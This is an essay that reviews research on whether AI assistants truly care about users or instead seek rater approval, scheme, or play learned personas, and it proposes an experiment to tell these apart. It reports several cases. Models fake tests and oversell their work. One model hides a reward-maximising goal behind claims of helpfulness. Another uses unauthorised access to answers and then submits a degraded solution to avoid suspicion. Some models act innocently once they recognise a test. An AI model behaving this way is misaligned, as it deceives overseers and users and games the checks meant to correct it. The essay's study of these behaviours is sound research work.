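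Other situations would expose the other dispositions. If the user wrote "just add up the columns and don't comment on anything else", a deferential assistant would not mention the rent increase, while a caring one would at least want to ask about it. An assistant that relies on habits might miss the increase if it appeared in a scanned letter from the landlord instead of a note on the sheet. One that enacts a character might miss it if a long, joking conversation had led it to play a different character.

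### Which of them might be cheaper than care

Aiming at expressed satisfaction is probably the strongest rival to care. "Thanks, that's a relief" appears in the conversation, but the assistant has to work out whether the family will be better off in December. Satisfaction may therefore be shorter to specify and quicker to assess. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 50 bits to connect people's good to the assistant's choices and 47 to connect their expressed satisfaction. If each extra bit halves a policy's probability, aiming at satisfaction is eight times as likely as care.

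Deference has a similar advantage when a request is precise, because the assistant can follow it without considering what is good for the user. The advantage shrinks when the request is vague. Interpreting "check my budget" sensibly, for example, requires most of the knowledge that care requires.

Habits take many bits to describe, but they are quick to use, and they avoid the inefficiency that Millidge, quoted by Belrose and Pope, sees in planners that can serve any goal. A pretrained network has already learned many habits from text, so fine-tuning may only need to strengthen some of them. Describing those changes could take far fewer bits than describing the habits themselves.

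Training that favours simplicity tends to produce the simplest disposition that fits the ratings, which may not be the one developers intended. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay agrees with much of their attack on counting arguments and expects networks to favour simpler goals over randomly chosen ones, but adds that the simplest generalisation may still be one that nobody wants.

### Whether an AI's care could be secretly false

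These comparisons assume there is a fact about which disposition an assistant has. Belrose and Pope think people often misunderstand what such a fact could be. They reject goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside an AI that explains its behaviour, as if one part of the network stored a goal and another part pursued whatever was stored there. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk about goals only summarises patterns in behaviour. An AI learns many rules of thumb for different contexts, and people may find it convenient to describe the result as pursuing a goal. The AI might even describe itself that way.

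If care consists only of dispositions to act, then an assistant really cares if it would act as a caring assistant would in every possible situation, and its care could not be feigned. A large enough set of good habits would then be a form of care rather than an alternative to it.

Belrose and Pope support their view with an imaginary system that plans operations for a hospital. It generates plans with a language model, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. This system has an explicit inner objective, but they argue that giving it ever more plans to choose from wouldn't lead it to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling surgery. It would find plans that the classifier wrongly rates as unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.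 The example is a good reason not to assume that a system with an inner objective is a scheming agent. It is less reassuring about care, because the patients still don't get their operations.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs that snap at flies. In a pond where nearly every small black dot is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will eat equally well, so natural selection can't favor either. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet, because frogs have no exact inner target that it had to get right. They say the same is true of training an AI.

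The strongest reply is to put the frog in a tank and flick black pellets past it. It will either snap at them or not, and the difference matters because a frog can't live on pellets. Two policies that behave alike throughout training can likewise differ in situations they haven't yet met, and the dispute about care concerns those situations.

Belrose and Pope accept the facts this reply relies on. In a footnote they write that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes "in some possible scenario", which allows two assistants to have different goals even if they agree on every budget in training. They also call it a major open question which learned patterns will become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

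Reductionism is compatible with the functional definition of care too. A reductionist can understand "because it benefits the person" as a claim about what the assistant's choice depends on, which doesn't require a goal slot. A caring assistant would stop warning the family if the landlord cancelled the rent increase, even if the rater still liked warnings, and would keep warning them while the increase stood, even if the rater started to dislike warnings. An assistant attached to expressed satisfaction would instead change its answer with the user's mood.

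Reductionism rules out worrying about a difference that could not show up in any situation. It also makes differences that appear only in bizarre situations less important in practice. But it is hard to predict which situations an assistant will meet, because developers keep giving assistants new tools and longer tasks.

### Characters learned from text

Some of the people who build Claude think that enacting a caring character is roughly what it does. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas. If a story is about David, who has to decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself, predicting the next sentence requires a model of what David wants. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users talk to that character.

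On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained network gives an 80% chance that the Assistant is a flatterer and a 20% chance that it is a candid bookkeeper. The bookkeeper volunteers unwelcome news 90% of the time and the flatterer 30%. After one training example in which the Assistant volunteers such news, the probability of the bookkeeper is

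0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

After three examples of candour, the probability that the Assistant is the candid character rather than the flatterer is about 87%, and after five it is about 98%. Examples where the two characters would act alike don't change this probability. An example in which raters reward the Assistant for keeping quiet favours the flatterer by 7 to 1, which nearly cancels two examples of candour that each favour the candid character by 3 to 1.

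Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect networks to fit their fine-tuning in this way. A pretrained network can already simulate people with almost any goals and beliefs. Developers mostly train assistants on conversations, and reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. Training also probably tends to adapt what a network already has instead of building something new, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. *The persona selection model*, the version of the essay posted for public comment, cites a study in which under 1% of the features researchers identified were specific to the fine-tuned model.

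Specifying a caring character therefore takes few extra bits, just enough to pick it out from the other characters the network can simulate. But specifying a flatterer may take equally few. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026), Evans, director of the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, discusses why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. One explanation is that a generally bad character is easier for training to find than one that is malicious about certain code and kind about everything else, because such an odd personality hardly appears in pretraining text.

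By the same reasoning, a generally caring character should be easier to find than one who cares about budgets but not about medical questions. But it doesn't favour caring characters over flattering ones, because human writing is full of both. Evans also thinks the character that companies want may be underrepresented in the text. People have only recently started writing about extremely capable and helpful AIs, and the AIs in the text are mostly older, weaker models or science-fiction machines that often turn bad.

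### Whether enacted care is care

An actor who plays a devoted nurse doesn't have to care about the patient. But actors have their own wishes outside the play, and it isn't clear that a language model has anything similar. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities without settling on one.

At one extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system. It runs a simulation, and any aims belong only to the character. If that character tells the family about the rent because they would otherwise run short, no other aim is directing its choice. This enacted care counts as care on the functional definition. Caring and enacting a caring character would then be the same disposition, and the ease of simulating characters would support the optimist's case.

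At the other extreme, the network may be an alien agent, which researchers call a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. It is a schemer if those reasons include a long-term goal. The network may also simulate a human-like actor who plays the Assistant. If the actor faithfully sets their own aims aside, the Assistant behaves as it would if it cared, for as long as the role lasts.

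The awkward cases fall between care and pretence. Marks and colleagues imagine a simple mechanism, a router, that chooses which character appears. If developers trained an assistant to hold users' attention, the router might learn to switch characters until it found one that the user liked talking to. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if no character did.

An appendix to *the persona selection model* shows how such switching could mislead people without any character lying. In its example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could simulate an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who doesn't know what happened, when asked about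 the Olympics.

An assistant could treat the family's budget in the same way. It might usually simulate a careful bookkeeper, but when the user sounds anxious, switch to a cheerful amateur who never checks notes against figures. The amateur might sincerely wish the family well, but the system as a whole would choose its answers based on the user's mood, so it wouldn't count as caring.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans currently guesses that models have little agency outside their characters, though he suggests the drive to get high scores may be a partial exception. If that drive belonged to no character, it would amount to approval-seeking behind a caring character.

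Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. One result would lead to a probability puzzle, which the model prefers, and the other to a request to work out how to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message. In one variant it wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before fine-tuning usually gave the two results about equal chances.

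The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the text even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. This is mildly encouraging, since one might expect a mere performance to stop when someone else is speaking. But the result is consistent with most of the possibilities. The character's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network itself may have acquired the preferences.

Even on the most favourable view, an enacted character's care might be patchy. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, and they cite research in which emotional conversations could make a model drift away from it. The model might therefore stop acting as the caring character when a user is in distress and especially needs it.

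One commenter on *the persona selection model* argues that its supporters could have explained the opposite of some of their best evidence just as easily, and asks them to make predictions in advance. Another expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues agree that much more fine-tuning could produce agency outside the characters, but they didn't find that their account predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when developers greatly increased such training.

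### Whether rough care would be enough

An assistant might have something close to care without quite having it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises the idea that an AI's motives have to be exactly right. He accepts it for an AI that will reshape the whole future to suit its values, because small errors in those values could ruin the result, but he doesn't think developers should be trying to build such an AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, so his goal is closer to deference than to care.

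The deference Carlsmith has in mind concerns actions more than outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie will refuse now, even if that means telling five lies later. Similarly, Carlsmith's ideal AI checks whether each action follows its instructions. It doesn't try to maximise how many instructions it follows over time, so it has no reason to prevent people from switching it off just so that it can follow more instructions later.

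Motives of this kind may work even if they are somewhat wrong. Carlsmith imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still be honest wherever it matters, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases. He also compares AIs to image classifiers, which recognise most cats in new photographs even though specially designed pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool them.

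Carlsmith suspects that recognising a cat requires a less accurate concept than creating the most cat-like image, because maximising a concept exposes its flaws. The same may be true of expressed satisfaction. An assistant that only avoids answers likely to leave people unhappy will help them most of the time, but one that searches for the answer that will earn the warmest thanks is much more likely to flatter them.

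However, Carlsmith is mainly asking whether an AI would turn down opportunities to seize power. An assistant attached to expressed satisfaction could turn down every such opportunity and still leave the family $3,000 short. A rough form of care might therefore be enough to prevent a catastrophe but not enough to support the optimist's conclusion that the model cares about the people it helps.

Carlsmith doesn't think safety would be easy either. An AI pursuing a long-term aim might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite cover, or its scruples might be too weak to stop it when the stakes are high. He thinks strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that AIs that might destroy the world need to be far more reliable than image classifiers. He thinks relying on strange motives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power might work, but it seems to him "extremely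 dangerous". He would rather first use AIs of intermediate ability, whose opportunities to misbehave can still be restricted, to help find a better method.

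## What experiments show

The dispute about care and pretence has relied mostly on thought experiments and on tests of simplicity in very small networks. Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments on models large enough to hold a conversation. Some test whether training on one kind of task changes how a model behaves in general, which matters because care is a general disposition. Others test whether models act on what they know about their raters.

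### From insecure code to a bad character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. The model also lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis.

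Betley and colleagues' control groups make the result more relevant to motives. A copy trained on secure code showed no such change. Another copy was trained on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That copy didn't become broadly misaligned in the original tests either. The assistant's answers were the same in both insecure sets, so the difference came from what the requests implied about its reasons for writing them. The researchers suggested that the second set could be explained without assuming bad intentions.

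*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why the model learns the broad disposition when the narrow habit would fit its training equally well. The researchers could train a model to misbehave in only one field, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, meaning that it fitted the training examples better for a given size of change to the network. It was also more stable, because small disturbances to the network damaged its fit less.

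*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a similar difficulty. The researchers tried 29 schedules for how fast a model learns, using one model and one kind of training data, and found none that fitted the data as well while leaving the model better behaved in general.

This is useful support for the Selection premise, because most earlier evidence that training favours simple solutions came from networks that started with random weights. Efficiency, as Soligo and colleagues use the term, is also fairly close to conditional description length, since both concern how much a solution adds to what the model already has.

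The experiment supports care only by analogy, because it compared a broad bad disposition with a narrow bad one, whereas care and approval-seeking are both broad. If training tends to produce whichever general rule covers all the examples, that is a reason to expect either of them rather than a long list of tricks. This supports the Coverage premise as an argument against an assistant made of separate habits, but it doesn't help decide between care and approval-seeking.

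The experiments also did not train a model on narrow good behaviour. Evans said in an 80,000 Hours interview (Qureshi, 2026) that he would expect the effect to be symmetrical, so that a misaligned model trained on ethical behaviour in one small domain would behave more ethically in others. He added that almost any kind of bad character counts as misaligned, whereas developers want one very particular kind of good character and want it to be extremely reliable. Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing good generalisation directly when they found that stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail, although none of the stories concerned blackmail.

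### Good behaviour that depends on the setting

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers can remove emergent misalignment by adding good examples to the training data. The experimenters trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual open questions, but it gave some when the experimenters reworded the questions to mention the sea. Asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip.

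Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a much larger effect. The table gives the share of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned, with and without an instruction to format them like code.

| Insecure code in the training mix | Ordinary questions | Questions formatted like code |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |

Training on good examples after the insecure code reduced misalignment more than mixing them in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time even in the code format, though this was still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. The control group from the original study also turned out to be more misaligned than it had seemed. When questions resembled requests for teaching material, copies of GPT-4.1 trained on the "legitimate" insecure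 code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

These results count against Persistence, the premise that a model that acts as care would in training will keep doing so elsewhere. An assistant might sincerely help with most requests but have learned, from one batch of careless ratings on spreadsheets, to reassure people about anything that looks like a spreadsheet. A developer who tested it on medical questions and short stories would miss the problem, which would then affect a family asking about its household budget.

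Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised training, in which a model imitates given answers, so their numbers may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But they cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic that used a realistic reinforcement-learning set-up. In that experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on conversations then removed the misalignment from conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks by itself.

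Other researchers doubt that the change in these models is as broad as "a bad character" suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 12 combinations of model and data set and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the bad training examples in the model's internal representations before the bad training. After training, prompts that lay further away tended to draw less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of -0.73. Models that were instead told to play an evil character showed no such pattern, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that training switches the whole model to an evil persona.

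They also found that putting the same content in a different format, such as code instead of a request for advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The internal change that bad medical advice caused in one model had almost nothing in common with the change that insecure code caused. Soligo and colleagues' comparison builds on the finding that different bad data sets produce much the same internal change, so this result makes it less certain that the comparison holds for every kind of training.

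The correlation has two weaknesses. In three of the four data sets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something evil. The AI judge's scores for the answers also correlated only moderately with human scores, at about 0.6. Still, a disposition could plausibly fall between a narrow habit and a new character, fading as requests become less familiar, and care could fade in the same way.

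Superficial features of the data can also mislead experimenters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad ones. Then the researchers noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, mostly on eight questions, but similar accidents could happen in ratings of helpfulness. If the candid answers about rent increases also happen to be longer, a model may learn to write long answers.

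### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier case of a network learning the wrong general rule. An agent learned to go right instead of fetching a coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it, though it still avoided obstacles competently.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at fetching it, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to fetch coins from the rest of it. The right goal was apparently easy to learn once "go right" occasionally failed, which is a reason to hope that a few well-chosen ratings could steer an assistant towards care.

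Varying the goal's location worked less well as a fix in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the agent still headed for the corner, even though this no longer worked every time. It learned to look for the cheese only when the region was quite large.

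In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, which had been only a means to the reward, for their own sake. An assistant could similarly come to pursue thanks, which are a sign of having helped.

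Moving the coin changed which rule earned the reward. The equivalent for an assistant is to reward candour in cases where its usual raters would have preferred reassurance, which requires somebody to notice those cases. The video game agents also had no model of whoever rewarded them. A language model that has one can respond to corrected ratings by updating its model of the rater.

### A model taught what its raters like

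In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a group at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks built a model that exploits what it has learned about how responses are scored in training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), using Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of the preference models that companies use in training. According to these documents, for instance, preference models give recipes a higher score if they include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.

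Next, the experimenters trained the model on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of this stage, so the model had encountered them in text but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. After the training, it exploited those five more often too. It had learned something more general than a list of rewarded biases, and it applied this to information about its raters that it had encountered only in text.

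This experiment shows that an ordinary language model can seek approval in the full sense. It can learn about its raters in one stage of training, learn to please them in another, and combine the two in new cases. In 2021, Christiano described such a policy as one that reuses what a model has learned about people. The experiment doesn't show how often training would produce this behavior by accident, because the developers built the training data to reward it.

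The training method mattered a great deal. When the experimenters trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, without comparing them with low-scoring ones, it exploited the held-out biases less often than before. They suspect that they filtered the data imperfectly and may have left in examples where a held-out bias was relevant but the answer ignored it. If they are right, a modest number of counterexamples was enough to keep the model from generalising its approval-seeking.

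Generalisation was weaker when the model learned of a bias from a news article. The experimenters gave it several articles, one of which mentioned something that preference models rate highly, and asked about a different article. The Llama model was only slightly more likely to follow this preference than a preference attributed to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer, and the difference could easily be chance. In the Anthropic model that Sheshadri and colleagues were copying, the same difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

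The model's behavior is also a reason to distrust what assistants say about their own motives. Before the last stage of training, it would explain when questioned that it was exploiting its raters' biases. After that stage, which trained it to conceal this, it almost never did, and it described its habits as ways of being helpful, in much the same words a caring assistant would use.

### Flattery and work that looks finished

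Real preference models already have biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested publicly available preference models on prompts in which the user states a mistaken belief. For each prompt, the models scored 64 generated answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

Preference models might sometimes favour agreement because they don't know the right answer, in which case deferring to the user could be reasonable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) controls for this by testing preference models only on questions they judged correctly when the user expressed no view. All five models tested still favoured agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, although the four newer ones did so much less than the oldest. The experimenters found no adjustment to the models' internal signals that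 reduced this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing some other damage.

The Fit premise requires care and pretence to score equally well, and on these prompts they don't. If one request in 20 contained such a mistake (an invented figure), agreement would score higher than correction on about 1.5–2% of all requests. In the toy calculation, 16 such comparisons cancel a 50-bit advantage for care, so the advantage would be gone after roughly 800 to 1,100 ratings. Better preference models would make it last longer.

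Flattery is poor evidence that a model is motivated by approval, because training that rewards agreement can make agreeing a habit without the model ever predicting what a particular rater would like.

Similar evidence from longer tasks appears in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from MIRI, a research institute that considers current AI development extremely dangerous. The memo quotes a 2026 essay by Greenblatt, who observes that AIs regularly oversell their work, leave out problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. It also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, frequently cheated on hard programming problems by faking tests. According to one user, the model apologised when caught and then went back to cheating in places that were harder to spot.

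An assistant like this might tell the family that it has checked the whole budget when it has only added up the columns. Such errors often make the work look better than it is. A merely careless assistant should also sometimes forget to mention things it has done well, so the pattern suggests that training has rewarded the appearance of success. It is harder to tell whether the models are aiming at approval or have simply picked up a confident way of reporting.

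Evans found that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, Claude's maker, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A caring assistant would give a possible investor its honest estimate, and it isn't obvious why a rater would prefer the biased one. The bias may be a small example of the third dispositions that pose a problem for the Coverage premise.

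### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best way to find out whether a model is pursuing the approval of a grader (the automated process that scores its answers) is to change what the model thinks the grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for scheming.

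The experimenters made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The experimenters then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

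| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that always did what the grader wanted would have a difference of 100 points. One that always followed the company's leaders would have a difference of -100, because the documents also swapped the leaders' wishes. A model that kept its promise for the supervisor's sake would have a difference of zero, since neither set of documents changes what the promise is worth to the supervisor. The later version's difference is much closer to 100 than to zero or -100.

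The result was similar when the documents described more trivial preferences, such as users liking one way of writing a loop in a program and the grader liking another. Across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little over the same period when the documents set two other parties against each other, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to anything it read.

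Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to use. The grader's supposed wishes shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

This is the most direct experimental evidence so far against the strong version of the optimist's argument. The need for extra machinery to predict a grader evidently didn't stop reinforcement learning from making o3 more responsive to graders. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers use more of this training, because finding out what the grader rewards works in nearly every task.

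However, an optimist can fairly reply that these versions of o3 were trained mainly for capabilities, without any safety training, so they are not the assistants that people use. The graders scored completed tasks, and the training may have contained little that rewarded benefiting anyone. The argument for care is about models that do well across varied ratings of helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as able to vary with the setting. They suggest that a model might be guided by users' satisfaction in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its reinforcement learning.

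The test also doesn't distinguish an approval-seeker from a schemer, since both would follow the grader while it has power over them. And a model can recognize the test. In one version, the experimenters simply told GPT-5.5 what the grader and the user wanted, and it treated the test as a trap and sided with the user. The invented documents are meant to avoid this by changing the model's beliefs before the test begins, but they have side effects. The earlier version of o3 broke its promise less often after reading either set, probably because their frequent discussion of honesty made the model think about it.

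### What models write about their own training

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they reason about whoever will judge the answer. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about graders.

According to Evans, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and that people wouldn't be happy to hear this. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant, which is a very plain form of feigned care.

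Most reports are more ambiguous. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasons about how its actions might shape later models. In some transcripts, it takes into account that a bad action could be reinforced and become more common. Nobody had asked it to, and the tests didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

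A schemer has to reason in this way to protect its goal. But GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers shared, and a caring model might also want its successors to keep caring. The transcripts show that the model has an ability that scheming requires, but they provide little evidence about its motives.

A case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a published account of the model's testing, looks worse. As Højmark and colleagues report it, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task, then submitted a deliberately degraded solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

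The model was evidently thinking about how its work would look to whoever checked it. But an approval-seeker and a schemer would both have a reason to avoid suspicion. A single case can't show how much the choice depended on being checked. For that, researchers would need to see what the model did in the same situation when it believed nobody would look.

It may also become harder to learn about a model from its written reasoning. OpenAI found that by the end of one long run of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about how it would be graded had become very elaborate in some scenarios. The researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in training or in an alignment test. Models could also identify a test correctly and still be wrong about what would earn a high score. An approval-seeking model that made this mistake might behave worse than its raters wanted, and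 for a while it might not look like an approval-seeker.

A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of care when the model recognises the test. MIRI cites work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which AIs knew when they were being tested and acted innocently to pass tests they would otherwise have failed. According to Højmark and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues also found that their alignment training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

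Evans told Qureshi that written reasoning is probably quite useful for detecting misalignment in current models, which aren't very strategic. But he added that models won't always reveal misalignment in their reasoning, and that it is unclear how reliable the method will be in future. Activation oracles, also discussed in the interview, are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. They can recover information that a model is hiding, but they also make up explanations. We would need more reliable methods than these to establish that a model tells a family about their rent because it benefits them, and not because a rater would approve.

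### The comparison nobody has made

Questioning a bilingual model about French text that its trainers can't read, as Christiano proposed in 2021, would be a cleaner test. If asked about the tone of a sentence, an honest model would report what it had understood from the French, while a model that predicted its raters' beliefs would report what an English speaker with a dictionary and a grammar book might believe.

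Nobody appears to have published the experiment in that form. It would be awkward to run now on an ordinary assistant, which has already been trained extensively to answer honestly in many languages, so an honest answer about tone might only reflect that training. Researchers would have to start from a model that had only been pretrained. The tests on o3 are in some ways a successor, since they also use situations in which two motives that fit the same training lead to different actions. They add a way to change the model's beliefs about its grader, but they start with models already partway through training and don't vary the models' knowledge.

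A direct test of the optimist's argument would compare care with approval-seeking in models that learned from the same ratings but differed in how well they understood the raters. Experimenters could do this with existing tools. They could give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of invented text about a group of raters, as in the work on hidden objectives. One copy would read nothing about the raters, another a rough description, and a third a detailed account of everything they tend to miss. Experimenters would then fine-tune all the copies identically on thousands of requests, always rating the helpful answer highest.

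Afterwards the experimenters would test each copy on new requests. In one test they would change what the model believes its raters like but keep the user's interests the same, and in the other they would change the user's interests but keep the raters' tastes the same. In the household budget example, the raters might come to dislike warnings, or the landlord might cancel the rent increase. The first change should affect the behavior of a model that seeks approval, and the second should affect one that cares about the user. Neither would affect a model that had only learned to compare notes with figures, unless the note itself changed.

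If care's advantage comes from not needing a rater model, copies that know nothing about their raters should mostly turn out caring, and approval-seeking should become more common as copies know more. The rate of increase would give a rough measure of how much complexity the extra knowledge adds. If knowing the raters made no difference, the Cost premise would be irrelevant, whichever disposition was more common. The best result for the optimist would be that even the best-informed copies usually cared, because today's assistants resemble those copies most. They begin fine-tuning already knowing a good deal about how people judge answers.

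The experimenters could then repeat everything with between 0% and 1% of the ratings wrong, as Cotra suggested. This would show how many predictable mistakes it takes to overturn whatever advantage care has, which has so far been estimated only in toy calculations.

Text about what raters like might change a model's motives as well as its knowledge, by suggesting that assistants are the kind of character who tries to please raters. The experimenters could check for this by writing some of the documents about assistants who know their raters' weaknesses but ignore them. They would also need many copies of the model in each group, because copies trained the same way can behave very differently. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, copies that differed only in their random seeds took on an unwanted identity anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time in response to the same prompt.

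A single test at the end of training would also not show when or why one motive overtook the other. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Applying a similar method to these copies might show whether approval-seeking spreads because raters reward it by mistake or because it is easier to learn.
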